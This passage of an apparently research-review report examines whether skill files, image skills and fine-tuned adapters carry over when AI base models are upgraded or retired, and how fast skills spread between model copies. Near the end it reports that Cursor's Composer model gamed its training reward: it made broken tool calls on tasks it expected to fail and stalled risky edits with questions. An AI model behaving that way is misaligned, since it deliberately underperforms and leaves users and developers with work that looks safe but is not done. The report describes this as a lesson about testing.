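| DeepSeek V3 | 13.0 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4.9 | 43.1 | 38.2 |

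Opus 4.6 itself went from 30.6 to 71.1 per cent. GPT-5.2 reached 69.8 per cent with packages it had written, so Opus's packages gave it 88 per cent of the gain it got from its own.

However, Zhang and colleagues developed each package on the same task they later tested it on, using up to five results from the official test. A package could therefore contain a script that more or less solves the task. Running such a script is much easier than working out the solution, which may be how Mistral Large 3 completed nearly nine times as many tasks. The experiment shows that models from different companies can use each other's packages, but not how much the packages would help with new tasks.

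Bao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more systematically in *SkillMentor*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, the mentor, to find an agent's weaknesses. The mentor explores a simulated environment and invents tasks, which both the agent and a stronger model attempt. The mentor then writes skills for the task where the agent falls furthest behind the stronger model. A skill enters the agent's library only if it raises the agent's score on that task by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

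Bao and colleagues built libraries for eight agents and tried every library on every agent. They used two tests. AppWorld consists of long tasks in simulated apps, and the other test covers calls to software functions. The table shows the percentage accuracy for two of the agents.

| Agent | Library built for | AppWorld | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No library | 30.0 | 47.8 |
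| Qwen3.5-9B | Itself | 41.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-0.6B | 41.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | No library | 24.4 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Itself | 35.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | 31.3 | 48.3 |

The 9B model did as well with the library from a model one-fifteenth its size as with its own. The 4B model gained about two thirds as much from the 9B model's library as from its own on AppWorld, and two fifths as much on function calls. Bao and colleagues attribute this to weaker agents failing in more ways, so that their libraries cover more. The 4B model's AppWorld library has 42 skills, compared with 29 in the 9B model's.

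This is encouraging for upgrades, because a new model is usually stronger than the one it replaces. But the mentor was always a version of the same 4B model, which may have made the eight libraries more alike than if each agent had written its own. The 9B model scored between 40.3 and 41.6 per cent on AppWorld whichever of the eight it used.

### Smaller gains on smaller models

Yang and colleagues moved skill files from GPT-5.4 to its smaller versions, mini and nano. The last column gives the score with a file optimised for the smaller model itself.

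| Model | Test | No file | GPT-5.4's file | Own file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Spreadsheets | 41.4 | 62.5 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Spreadsheets | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Theorems | 36.8 | 44.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Theorems | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | Theorems | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 |

GPT-5.4's spreadsheet file added 21.1 points to that model's own score, 9.4 to mini's and 3.0 to nano's. Nano could use a spreadsheet file, since its own added 19 points, but GPT-5.4's did not suit it. On the theorem questions, however, nano gained more than mini from GPT-5.4's file and did slightly better with it than with its own.

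*SkillAdam* (2026) describes a variant of the loop that keeps a list of known problems and attempted fixes, and makes smaller edits after a revision that helped some tasks and hurt others. Its developers moved files from GPT-5.5 to the older and smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Across six tests, the files raised GPT-5.4-mini's average from 48.9 to 67.8 per cent, a gain of about 19 points, compared with about 23 on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4-mini gained less than GPT-5.5 on four of the tests and more on two.

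The developers also report that mini kept 81.3 per cent of GPT-5.5's performance. That figure is mini's score with the file divided by GPT-5.5's score with the same file, so it includes what mini could already do without the file. When neither model has a file, the ratio is 78 per cent.

They also moved SkillOpt's files from GPT-5.5 to mini. On spreadsheets, mini scored 61.4 with the transferred file, while Yang and colleagues report 47.5 with a file optimised on mini itself. So a stronger model's file can sometimes work better than one optimised on the weaker model, despite what Bao and colleagues found. But on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the transferred file lowered mini's score from 73.1 to 66.4 per cent.

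### Workarounds that harm a better model

Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, found a much worse failure. Their system writes the skill file from a permanent set of notes on recurring errors, successful strategies and rejected edits. They developed files with several models and then swapped them between the models. On spreadsheets, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50.5 per cent with no file, 76.6 with its own and 18.1 with the file from Qwen3.5-4B.

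The small model's file was full of workarounds like rule 4 in the invented example. It recommended single-line Python commands and particular ways of converting text strings, which prevented crashes in the small model but stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts. The file also split spreadsheet checks into many small steps, and Gemini sometimes reached its action limit before finishing the task.

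Tang and colleagues also gave Qwen3.5-4B's files to Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much larger model in the same family.

| Test | No file | Qwen3.5-4B's file | Own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem questions | 33.9 | 62.6 | 61.9 |
| Web search | 27.5 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| Long documents | 42.1 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Household tasks | 52.8 | 72.1 | 77.6 |

On four of the five tests, the smaller model's file provided most or all of the benefit of a new file. On spreadsheets it provided none, while a new file doubled the score, a gain of 41 points. An operator who checked only that the old file did no harm would have missed that gain.

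In the test with long documents, the 4B model's file lowered that model's own score from 30.2 to 28.5 per cent but raised the 27B model's by 10.8 points. According to Tang and colleagues, the small model lost track of the search instructions in a long document, while the larger one could follow them. A file that doesn't help the old model may therefore be worth trying again after an upgrade.

Using records from several models can make a file less dependent on any one of them. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 382 workplace tasks to study this in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*. In tests across models, files from several models' records reached 73.1 per cent accuracy. Files from a single model's records reached 36.0 to 59.4 per cent, and weaker models' records tended to produce better files than stronger models' did.

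Files can also become too specialised for one kind of work. Belikova and colleagues developed two versions of a skill for handling PDF documents, one for project managers' tasks and one for data scientists' tasks. The versions raised scores on their own tasks by 11.7 and 6.2 points respectively, but using each on the other's tasks lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Managers mostly needed summaries of the documents, while data scientists needed the data in them.

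### Skills written as images

An optimiser can only change words by trial and error, because words cannot be adjusted gradually. In *SKILL.PNG*, Seeth, Kempkes and colleagues (2026) replace the text with an image, whose pixels can be. They start with a plain grey square and show it to a model along with a task. They then calculate how each pixel affects the probability of the correct answer and adjust the pixels in many small steps, keeping the model's weights fixed.

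The finished image looks like coloured noise. It takes up 64 to 256 tokens of the model's input, while the text skills in the same study averaged 937 to 1,963. It significantly outperformed SkillOpt's text in nine of 16 combinations of model and test.

The skill in such a file may not work on another model, even though any model that reads images can load the file. An image optimised on Qwen3.5-4B changed the scores of Google's Gemma 4 E4B by between −2.0 and +1.7 points. Optimising one image on both models together raised Gemma's scores by 11.7 to 35.1 points on three of the four tests, but did not help two models left out of the optimisation.

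The researchers also asked the models to describe the images. Qwen3.5-9B described its own images as noise or corrupted in 1 per cent of its answers, while the three other models described the same images that way in 52 to 82 per cent of theirs. An image skill given to another model may therefore load but not work, much like an adapter copied to a separately trained model.

The text skills in this study did not transfer well either. SkillOpt's files from Qwen3.5-4B raised the three other models' quiz scores by 1.9 to 5.9 points and had no significant effect on the other three tests. But there was little improvement to transfer, because the files had raised Qwen3.5-4B's own scores by only 2.3, 6.7 and 3.1 points on three tests and lowered its score by 2.5 points on the fourth.

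### Do the tests cross generations?

To test an upgrade directly, researchers would develop a file with one model and give it to that model's successor at a similar size. They would then compare the successor's scores with that file, with no file, and with a new file developed using the successor itself. The transfer experiments differ from this design in several ways.

| Study | Direction of transfer | What changes |
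|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 to six other models | Maker, size or an older version |
| Bao and colleagues | Among eight models of up to 9B | Size, maker and age |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 to mini and nano | Size |
| *SkillAdam* | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4-mini | Size and an older version |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.6-27B, among others | Size and a newer version |
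| Seeth and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B to three other models | Size and maker |

Four of the studies include some transfers from a newer model to an older one. Tang and colleagues, for example, also gave Qwen3.6-27B's files to the older Qwen3.5 models. Bao and colleagues' grid has transfers in both directions, including some from older to newer models by different makers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 40.8 per cent on AppWorld with a library built for Mistral 7B, a much older model, almost the same as with its own library. Tang and colleagues' Qwen test is the closest to an upgrade within one family, but the new model is also nearly seven times as large as the old one.

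Yang and colleagues' results for three successive GPT models provide some indirect evidence. As a baseline, they tested skill files written by human experts, one for each of the six tests, and used the same files with each model. The table gives averages over the six tests.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 51.3 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Expert's file | 58.0 | 67.2 | 73.7 |
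| File optimised for the model | 67.9 | 72.4 | 82.3 |

The experts' files added about 7 points to GPT-5.2's average, 8 to GPT-5.4's and 15 to GPT-5.5's. The file for household tasks lowered GPT-5.2's score by 12 points but raised GPT-5.5's by 8. These results support Letta's view that newer models benefit more from the same text, but they cover only one family of models and only files that people wrote.

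The newer models did not make the files unnecessary. GPT-5.5 without a file scored 9 points lower than GPT-5.2 with its own optimised file, so an operator who upgraded and discarded the file would have had a worse agent.

### Patel's objection

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubts that notes can replace practice. In his 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner*, he writes that a child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening to the sound and adjusting. He imagines a teacher who instead sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker's music without having practised. Patel argues that nobody would learn this way, however much the teacher improved the notes, and that users have no other way to teach a language model.

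He thinks written summaries work better in software engineering, where most of the work is already text, than they would in other jobs. Even there, he has seen the coding agent Claude Code undo a hard-won improvement because a session summary left out the reason for the improvement.

SkillOpt's loop is close to the procedure Patel imagines, in that every attempt starts afresh and only the notes improve. The results show that this can work well when a model already has the abilities a task requires. Qwen3.5-4B completed 30.6 per cent of the simulated household tasks without a file and 81.3 per cent with one. It could already read and choose an action, so it needed the file only for things like keeping track of where it had already looked. Patel's student, by contrast, cannot yet play the instrument.

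Notes helped much less on a harder planning task. *SkillAdam* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 travel plans that had to meet many conditions at once. The model completed none without notes, one with SkillOpt's notes and seven with SkillAdam's.

### Text compared with fine-tuning

Seeth and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter for each model and test, which allows a direct comparison with skills written as text. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen3.5-9B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. GPT-6 Luna (a cheaper OpenAI model) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 were the optimisers that wrote the text.

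| Model and method | Quiz questions | Tool calls | Theorems | Travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no skill | 71.1 | 47.8 | 46.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen, text by GPT-6 Luna | 73.8 | 51.4 | 46.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen, adapter | 82.9 | 51.6 | 80.3 | 83.8 |
| Nemotron, no skill | 65.3 | 30.9 | 54.4 | 24.8 |
| Nemotron, text by GPT-6 Luna | 68.0 | 31.3 | 57.3 | 26.9 |
| Nemotron, text by Sonnet 5.5 | 69.1 | 40.6 | 60.3 | 43.4 |
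| Nemotron, adapter | 81.6 | 39.4 | 82.4 | 77.4 |

The best text skill did about as well as the adapter on tool calls for both models, but far worse on the other tests. For Qwen, text raised the average over the four tests by 6 points, compared with 27 for the adapter. An adapter that kept only a quarter of that gain after a model upgrade would still do slightly better than the text did on its original model.

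Part of the adapter's advantage probably comes from learning features of the test. The adapters for the theorem questions were trained on only 73 examples. Seeth and colleagues think it more likely that these adapters picked up the answer format or patterns in the options than that they taught a small model to do research mathematics. The result for text also depends heavily on which model writes it. Sonnet 5.5's text outperformed GPT-6 Luna's on all four tests, by 16.6 points on travel planning.

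Text has done better in other comparisons. Yang and colleagues cite GEPA, an earlier method in which a model revises prompts after reading records of its attempts. GEPA outperformed reinforcement learning on several agent tasks. Letta suggests that text has an advantage there because a written review can identify the step that failed, while reinforcement learning often provides only a single score. Seeth and colleagues' adapters did not have this disadvantage because they were trained on the correct answers. Fine-tuning may therefore be better when an operator has many correct answers, and text when the operator has only a few scored attempts.

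### Putting the text into the weights

One reply to Patel is that the notes can be a starting point for training. Letta predicts that developers will eventually distil text memories into weights, so that the model doesn't have to read a long file every time. The model with the file in its input can act as the teacher for the same model without the file. Letta also suggests using the text to generate practice conversations, or to write the criteria for grading answers in reinforcement learning. After an upgrade, the developer could repeat the process with the new model and the same file.

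Both Letta and Yang and colleagues propose this as a future step but do not test it. In related work, Bao and colleagues describe SKILL0, a method that trains an agent with skill files and gradually removes them so that the agent learns to work without them.

Distillation from notes can pass on only what a model can do after reading them. If no student can play the saxophone after reading the teacher's instructions, other students have no good playing to imitate. Reinforcement learning can go further, because if the notes lead to a few early successes, training can reward those and the model can improve through practice. But whatever it learns beyond the notes exists only in its weights, so at the next upgrade the developer again has to copy it, distil it or train it afresh.

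## Records from deployed systems

When a company fine-tunes a commercial model, the provider usually decides when to retire the base model, and the fine-tune stops working on that date or some months later. OpenAI, Microsoft, Apple and two hosts of open models have published rules for these retirements, but none of the rules provides for moving an old fine-tune to the new base model. Customers have to fine-tune again or test whether the new model can do the job without fine-tuning.

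### OpenAI's wind-down

In August 2023, OpenAI started selling a service that let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 themselves. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*.

In 2026 OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its public list of retirements. From 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. From 2 July, OpenAI also refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a training job. Existing fine-tunes keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base model.

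A fine-tune can last only a short time. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, would end on 23 October 2026, along with its fine-tunes. The model's version date is 14 April 2025, so a fine-tune trained that day would have lasted 557 days, or about 18 months. One trained on 1 January 2026 would have lasted less than ten months. By mid-November, GPT-4.1 nano was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead on schedule.

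In August, OpenAI was recommending an untuned model, GPT-5.4 nano, to customers with GPT-4.1 nano fine-tunes. On 1 October it announced that GPT-5.4 nano would shut down on 1 April 2027. A customer who followed the August advice and switched on the last possible day would have 160 days before having to switch again.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that the larger models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini version of each) would shut down on 14 January 2027. It recommends an untuned GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four. OpenAI's stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gave three months' notice for these models and gives no reason for the shorter period.

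The shutdown comes eight days after the last date for new training. OpenAI's developer guide, *Model optimization*, still describes the fine-tuning methods. OpenAI lists models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o families for every method except one, which works only on reasoning models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, on the company's forum, a customer names o4-mini as the only choice for that method, and OpenAI scheduled o4-mini fine-tunes to end in October. So hardly any fine-tunes made through the service will still be running after 14 January, except where OpenAI agrees to sell a customer dedicated capacity for an old model.

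### Longer support at Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and retires fine-tuned versions of them in two phases. It first stops new training and later stops running existing fine-tunes. The table compares the dates on Microsoft's schedule of June 2026 with OpenAI's.

| Base model | Version date | OpenAI stops running fine-tunes | Microsoft stops running fine-tunes |
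|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 14 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

A fine-tune of GPT-4.1 nano can last up to 30 months at Microsoft and 18 at OpenAI, so its maximum lifetime depends on which company runs it.

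Microsoft first extended support for GPT-4o fine-tunes in 2025, explaining that not every customer could retrain and evaluate a model in the few months left. Demand continued into 2026, when *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. Support was then due to end on 31 March 2027, and Microsoft has since postponed that date by six months.

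The extra time only postpones the loss of the skill. Microsoft advises customers moving to a replacement to use prompting and fine-tuning "as needed to match prior accuracy", so it evidently expects that accuracy may drop at first. It waits until 90 to 120 days before a base model retires to name the official replacement, in case a better candidate appears. Without the extra year, a customer would have to retrain and test within that period.

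In *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model*, a developer reports that their tuned Gemini model was due to expire on 5 February 2026, the day Google was due to discontinue its base model. The developer asks whether they will have to pay for tuning again each time the base model changes.

### Apple's version rule

Apple let app developers train adapters for the language model built into its phones and computers. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* required a separate adapter for each version of the training toolkit, because each version contained the files of one particular base model. An app with users on different operating system versions might need several adapters of about 160 MB each, and each device would download the one that matched. Apple changed the base model even between the toolkit's two test releases.

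Apple recommended training an adapter on 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. It warned developers that they would have to retrain for system updates, so each developer had to carry out the data replay. Because this required keeping a dataset and a way to test each new adapter, Apple advised developers to try prompting first.

Developers could no longer retrain their adapters starting with the 2026 systems. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked when the toolkit for version 27 of the operating systems would appear. Someone evidently on Apple's staff replied that Apple no longer supports adapters as of that version, but gave no reason. In the same year, Apple announced that it had rebuilt the built-in model "from the ground up" and that the new one follows instructions better.

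Developers can still run their own fine-tunes, since Apple's software also lets apps use other models on the device. But the app must then supply the base model as well as the adapter. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Qwen3-1.7B takes up 3.4 GB, about 21 times as much as one of Apple's adapters. Compression would shrink the model, but not to the size of an adapter.

### Hosts of open models

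With an open model, the customer can keep both parts of the fine-tune, the adapter and the base model. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, lets its customers download both. Its *Deploying Trained Models* stresses that an adapter needs the exact base it was trained on, which may differ from the public weights of the same name.

A customer who wants to run several adapters on one base model may choose a configuration that Fireworks AI has not validated for that exact model version. The system then ignores the choice without showing an error and uses default software that cannot load the adapters. The customer may get answers from the plain base model, with no obvious sign that the skill is missing.

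Fireworks AI and Together AI give much shorter notice before removing a model than OpenAI or Microsoft. Fireworks AI promises at least two weeks for models on its shared servers (*Do you provide notice before removing model availability?*), and Together AI gives two or three weeks for most models (*Deprecations*). If Together AI considers a new version to be an improvement of the same model, it redirects customers' requests to it after only three days. These redirects are meant for versions with the same architecture, but one sends requests from a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion. An adapter made for the smaller model would not fit the larger one.

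On 29 July 2026, Together AI closed dozens of older models to new fine-tuning. It suggests Qwen3.5-2B as a replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, although about half of the matrices in an adapter trained on the old model have nowhere to attach in the new one. Other suggested replacements differ more from the original. Together AI points customers who tuned the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million weights, to a Qwen model three times its size, and those who tuned Llama 3.2 1B to the older Llama 3.1 8B. In these cases, customers who retrain also have to pay to run a larger model.

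Customers can keep using many retired open models as a base if they pay to rent a dedicated server. When OpenAI retires a model, its customers lose access to the weights altogether.

### Does the new model already have the skill?

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the wind-down to developers. The company wrote that its recent base models, including GPT-5.5, follow instructions and formats far more reliably than earlier ones. It said prompting had become cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". If a new model can already do what customers trained the old one to do, they don't need to carry the fine-tune over.

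tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) makes the same case and proposes a way to test it:

residual lift = score of the old fine-tune − score of the new model with a good prompt

The post argues that this number shrinks with each new model release, because newer models can already do most of what companies used fine-tuning for, such as setting output format and tone. It adds that most teams never calculate the number.

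The residual lift can vary a lot even within one update. Between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, it was −4.0 points for the Sinhala fine-tune and +15.5 for the Turkish one, if we use the new model's ordinary score in place of its score with a good prompt.

A negative residual lift is a good reason to stop using the old model, but fine-tuning might improve the new model by just as much as it improved the old one. Most of OpenAI's customers could not test this, because the service offered only older models for fine-tuning. They had to choose between a tuned old model and an untuned new one. As the new models improved, more customers would have chosen the untuned one even if fine-tuning was as useful as ever. The fall in demand that OpenAI describes may therefore be partly due to the lack of newer models to fine-tune.

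Companies may also give up fine-tuning because it is a nuisance to maintain, whether or not the next model has the skill. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives.

The reason in OpenAI's email also covers only part of what the company says fine-tuning is for. Besides consistent formatting, OpenAI lists these advantages over prompting alone:

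- Training can use more examples than fit into a single request.
- Prompts can be shorter, which saves money and time at scale.
- A company can train on private data without including it as examples in every request.
- A small, cheap model can learn to do one task very well.

A better base model doesn't automatically provide these. If a company replaces a fine-tune with a 1,000-token file of instructions and handles a million requests a month, its models process an extra billion tokens a month. Whether prompting is cheaper therefore depends on how often the company uses the skill. A small tuned model may have no equally cheap replacement, even when a larger new model can match its accuracy.

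Private knowledge is the clearest example of what a new release will lack. A new base model may write better database queries in general, but it will not contain the fact that one company's order totals include tax. It will also lack a user's personal taste. In the Heirloom study, newer models with only the vendor's general adapter scored 12 to 15 points below the old personal models. An operator can put some of this knowledge into a text skill.

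### What customers say they lost

Some of OpenAI's customers report in a forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, that prompting has not been enough. One uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters and says that neither a prompt nor retrieval, which adds relevant documents to the model's input, gives a character a solid and consistent personality. Another had tuned a model for work in a particular profession and finds general models not accurate enough. Neither gives any scores. The second customer doesn't say which general models failed, so that complaint may be about older ones.

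In its guidance, OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as concise and direct by default, and tells developers that products for customers may need explicit instructions about personality and warmth. Newer models follow such instructions better, so a good prompt may restore much of the old fine-tune's tone. But someone has to notice what has changed and describe it, which the fine-tune had made unnecessary.

The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is a related case, although GPT-4o is a general model, not a fine-tune. OpenAI (2026) reports that it withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users objected. They wanted more time to move uses such as creative brainstorming, and they preferred how GPT-4o talked. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. A new model can evidently be better at most tasks and still lack a quality that some people valued in the old one.

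According to *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026), large developers increasingly train their models for a few uses and for their own harnesses, which makes the models less general. A harness is the program around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. A company whose work differs from those uses could find the next model harder to adapt by prompting, at the same time as the option of fine-tuning disappears.

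### Companies that train continuously

Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* says a few companies train models more than ever, including Cursor and Cognition, which make coding agents. They run reinforcement learning continuously in their own production environments, with specialist teams and their own GPU clusters. According to Arize, everyone else now improves the harness instead of training models. Arize sells software for monitoring AI products, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

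When a company like Cursor changes its base model, it keeps the tasks, graders and logs from earlier work and can use them to train the new model. That should make an upgrade much easier than it is for a customer who has only a fine-tune on someone else's server. However, Sawers, who also discusses both companies, does not describe any specific move from one base model to another. It remains unclear how much of the old model's skill carries over to the new one, or how much of the training the companies have to repeat.

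### Image models and their adapters

People who make images with open models share many adapters and full fine-tunes, usually for a style or a character. Hosts retire these with the base model or soon after. On 22 August 2024, Together AI removed Stable Diffusion v1.5 from its shared servers, along with Realistic Vision, Openjourney and Analog Diffusion, three fine-tunes from the same family. On 25 February 2026, it removed FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model, and the separate service that ran adapters for it. It offers no on-demand dedicated server for either.

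Anyone who had downloaded the files could keep using them with the old base model. It is much less clear what happened to the styles after people moved to newer models. The Qualcomm experiments moved style adapters only within a model family. A removal date doesn't show whether the makers of a style retrained it, converted it or abandoned it.

### The missing measurements

Nearly all these records cover access to models, not how well the models performed. OpenAI recommends that customers run typical requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. Together AI suggests a small test on real traffic, because replacement models "rarely behave identically". But customers keep the results, and none of the providers publishes scores for its customers' fine-tunes before and after a change of base model.

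Forum posts probably overrepresent complaints, because a customer whose old prompt worked perfectly on the new model has little reason to write about it. They show that some skills did not survive, but not what share, so they can't fill the gap. The providers' general statements may instead understate the losses. The "fewer use cases" OpenAI describes could partly reflect customers who gave up a useful skill because there was no convenient way to keep it.

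OpenAI is also retiring Evals, its main tool for such comparisons, which customers used to test models on their own tasks. The service was due to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to shut down on 30 November, six weeks before the GPT-4.1 fine-tunes end. OpenAI directs customers to Promptfoo, another testing program.

To compare a fine-tuned model with a later one, a customer has to run the old model on a fixed set of inputs before the shutdown date and save its answers, along with the correct answers where they are known. The customer could then count negative flips on any later model. The saved answers could also serve as training examples for distilling the old skill into an open model.

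## Models of how fast skills can spread

Copies of one base model can share a new skill in seconds by loading the same adapter. When the base model changes, the developer usually has to spend hours retraining the adapter, or much longer if someone has to gather the training data again. Several forecasts of fast AI progress rely on sharing between copies, so they depend on how often the base model changes and how much developers must rebuild each time.

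### The claim that copies learn together

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern neural networks, has said in several lectures that identical digital agents can share what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he says that thousands of these agents can study thousands of different datasets and combine what they learn by averaging their weight changes. According to the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, this makes copies of "exactly the same neural network" millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

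A little algebra shows why averaging works. Suppose k copies start from the same weights, and each takes one training step of size η on its own data. If gᵢ is the gradient for copy i, the average of their weight changes is

−η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ) / k

If the datasets are equal in size, this is exactly the step a single model would take on all the data. Developers already train large models this way, with many GPUs each holding a copy of the model and combining their gradients after every step.

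The equality holds for one step. If the copies learn separately for months, they compute their later gradients at different weights, and averaging no longer gives the same result as joint training. Averaging also dilutes rare skills. If only one of 1,000 copies has learned to file a certain tax form, the average contains a thousandth of that copy's weight change. Adding the changes keeps each at full strength, but they can interfere, which may be why Ilharco and colleagues' combined image models lost some accuracy.

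Hinton's 2023 abstract also describes a case where averaging is impossible. An analog computer could learn by using the quirks of its own hardware, but its weights would then be useless on any other machine. A newer computer would have to learn by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process". A new base model is in a similar position because the old weights, even if stored perfectly, fit only the old network. But the old model can answer prompts at any time, which makes imitation much easier here than Hinton's description suggests; the phone in the Heirloom study needed less than an hour.

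In his essay on AI timelines for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines models that learn on the job and combine what all their copies have learned, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the economy. He thinks such an AI might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel passes on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do jobs and bring what they learn back to a "hive mind model", which would distil it in batches. Because distillation works through outputs, this approach could in principle survive a change of architecture, which averaging could not. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel acknowledges that merging many users' separately updated weights into one model may be harder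 than updating the weights for one user, but he expects developers to solve this eventually.

He also predicts in that piece that AIs will become more different as they learn from different experience. That would make pooling harder, because the copies would be even less like the identical networks in Hinton's argument.

### Sharing within one generation

The table shows how long it takes to send an adapter or a whole model over a 1 gigabit per second link, which carries 125 MB a second.

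| File | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B | 35 MB | 0.28 seconds |
| Qwen3-1.7B itself | 3.4 GB | 27 seconds |
| 2,000 adapters | 70 GB | 9 minutes |
| Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights | about 1 TB | 2 hours 13 minutes |

Sending the adapter to 1,000 machines one after another would take 280 seconds. If every machine that has the adapter sends it to one other in each round, the number of machines with it doubles each time, and all 1,000 have it after ten rounds, or about 2.8 seconds.

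Data centres have much faster links, so even whole models move in seconds. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that sending Kimi K2 from 32 training machines to 32 machines that run the model took 7.2 seconds, compared with 53 seconds for the standard method. vLLM (2026) reports 7.53 seconds for a version of Kimi K2 that is about twice the size because it uses two bytes per weight. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K2, states on PyPI's *Checkpoint Engine* page that its tool updates the model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds.

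Developers built these tools for reinforcement learning, in which the machines that attempt the tasks need the latest weights after every update. Adapters further reduce the amount of data sent. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system that can train several adapters on one base model at once and sends out only the adapters that changed after each step.

In practice, sending is only a small part of the delay. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into a new version in about five hours. The system collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then runs tests and releases the new version only if it finds no significant regressions. In a comparison with live users, this training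 increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 per cent.

Cursor's experience also shows why the tests are necessary, since a bad habit spreads through shared weights as quickly as a useful skill. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it received no penalty for them. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written.

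### Sharing with the next generation

Xu and colleagues estimated that retraining 2,000 adapters would take 8,000 GPU-hours, or four hours per adapter on one GPU. The whole job would take eight hours with 1,000 GPUs and four hours with 2,000. Adding more GPUs would not shorten it further unless the provider split individual adapters' training across several GPUs.

A single adapter therefore takes four hours to retrain and 0.28 seconds to send, so retraining takes about 50,000 times as long. For the collection of 2,000, retraining takes about 50 times as long, because 1,000 GPUs can retrain many adapters at the same time, while one link needs nine minutes to send them all.

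Testing narrows the gap much further. Suppose the provider needs five hours to test a skill before releasing it, which is the length of Cursor's entire cycle. Sharing the old adapter among copies of the same base model then takes five hours and a fraction of a second. Retraining the collection for a new base model and testing it takes 13 hours, less than three times as long.

These figures assume that the provider kept the training data. If nobody did, and the old fine-tune is no longer available to teach the new model, someone has to gather the experience again. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, estimates in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that if 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Gathering that data would take several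 hundred times as long as the 8 hours of retraining.

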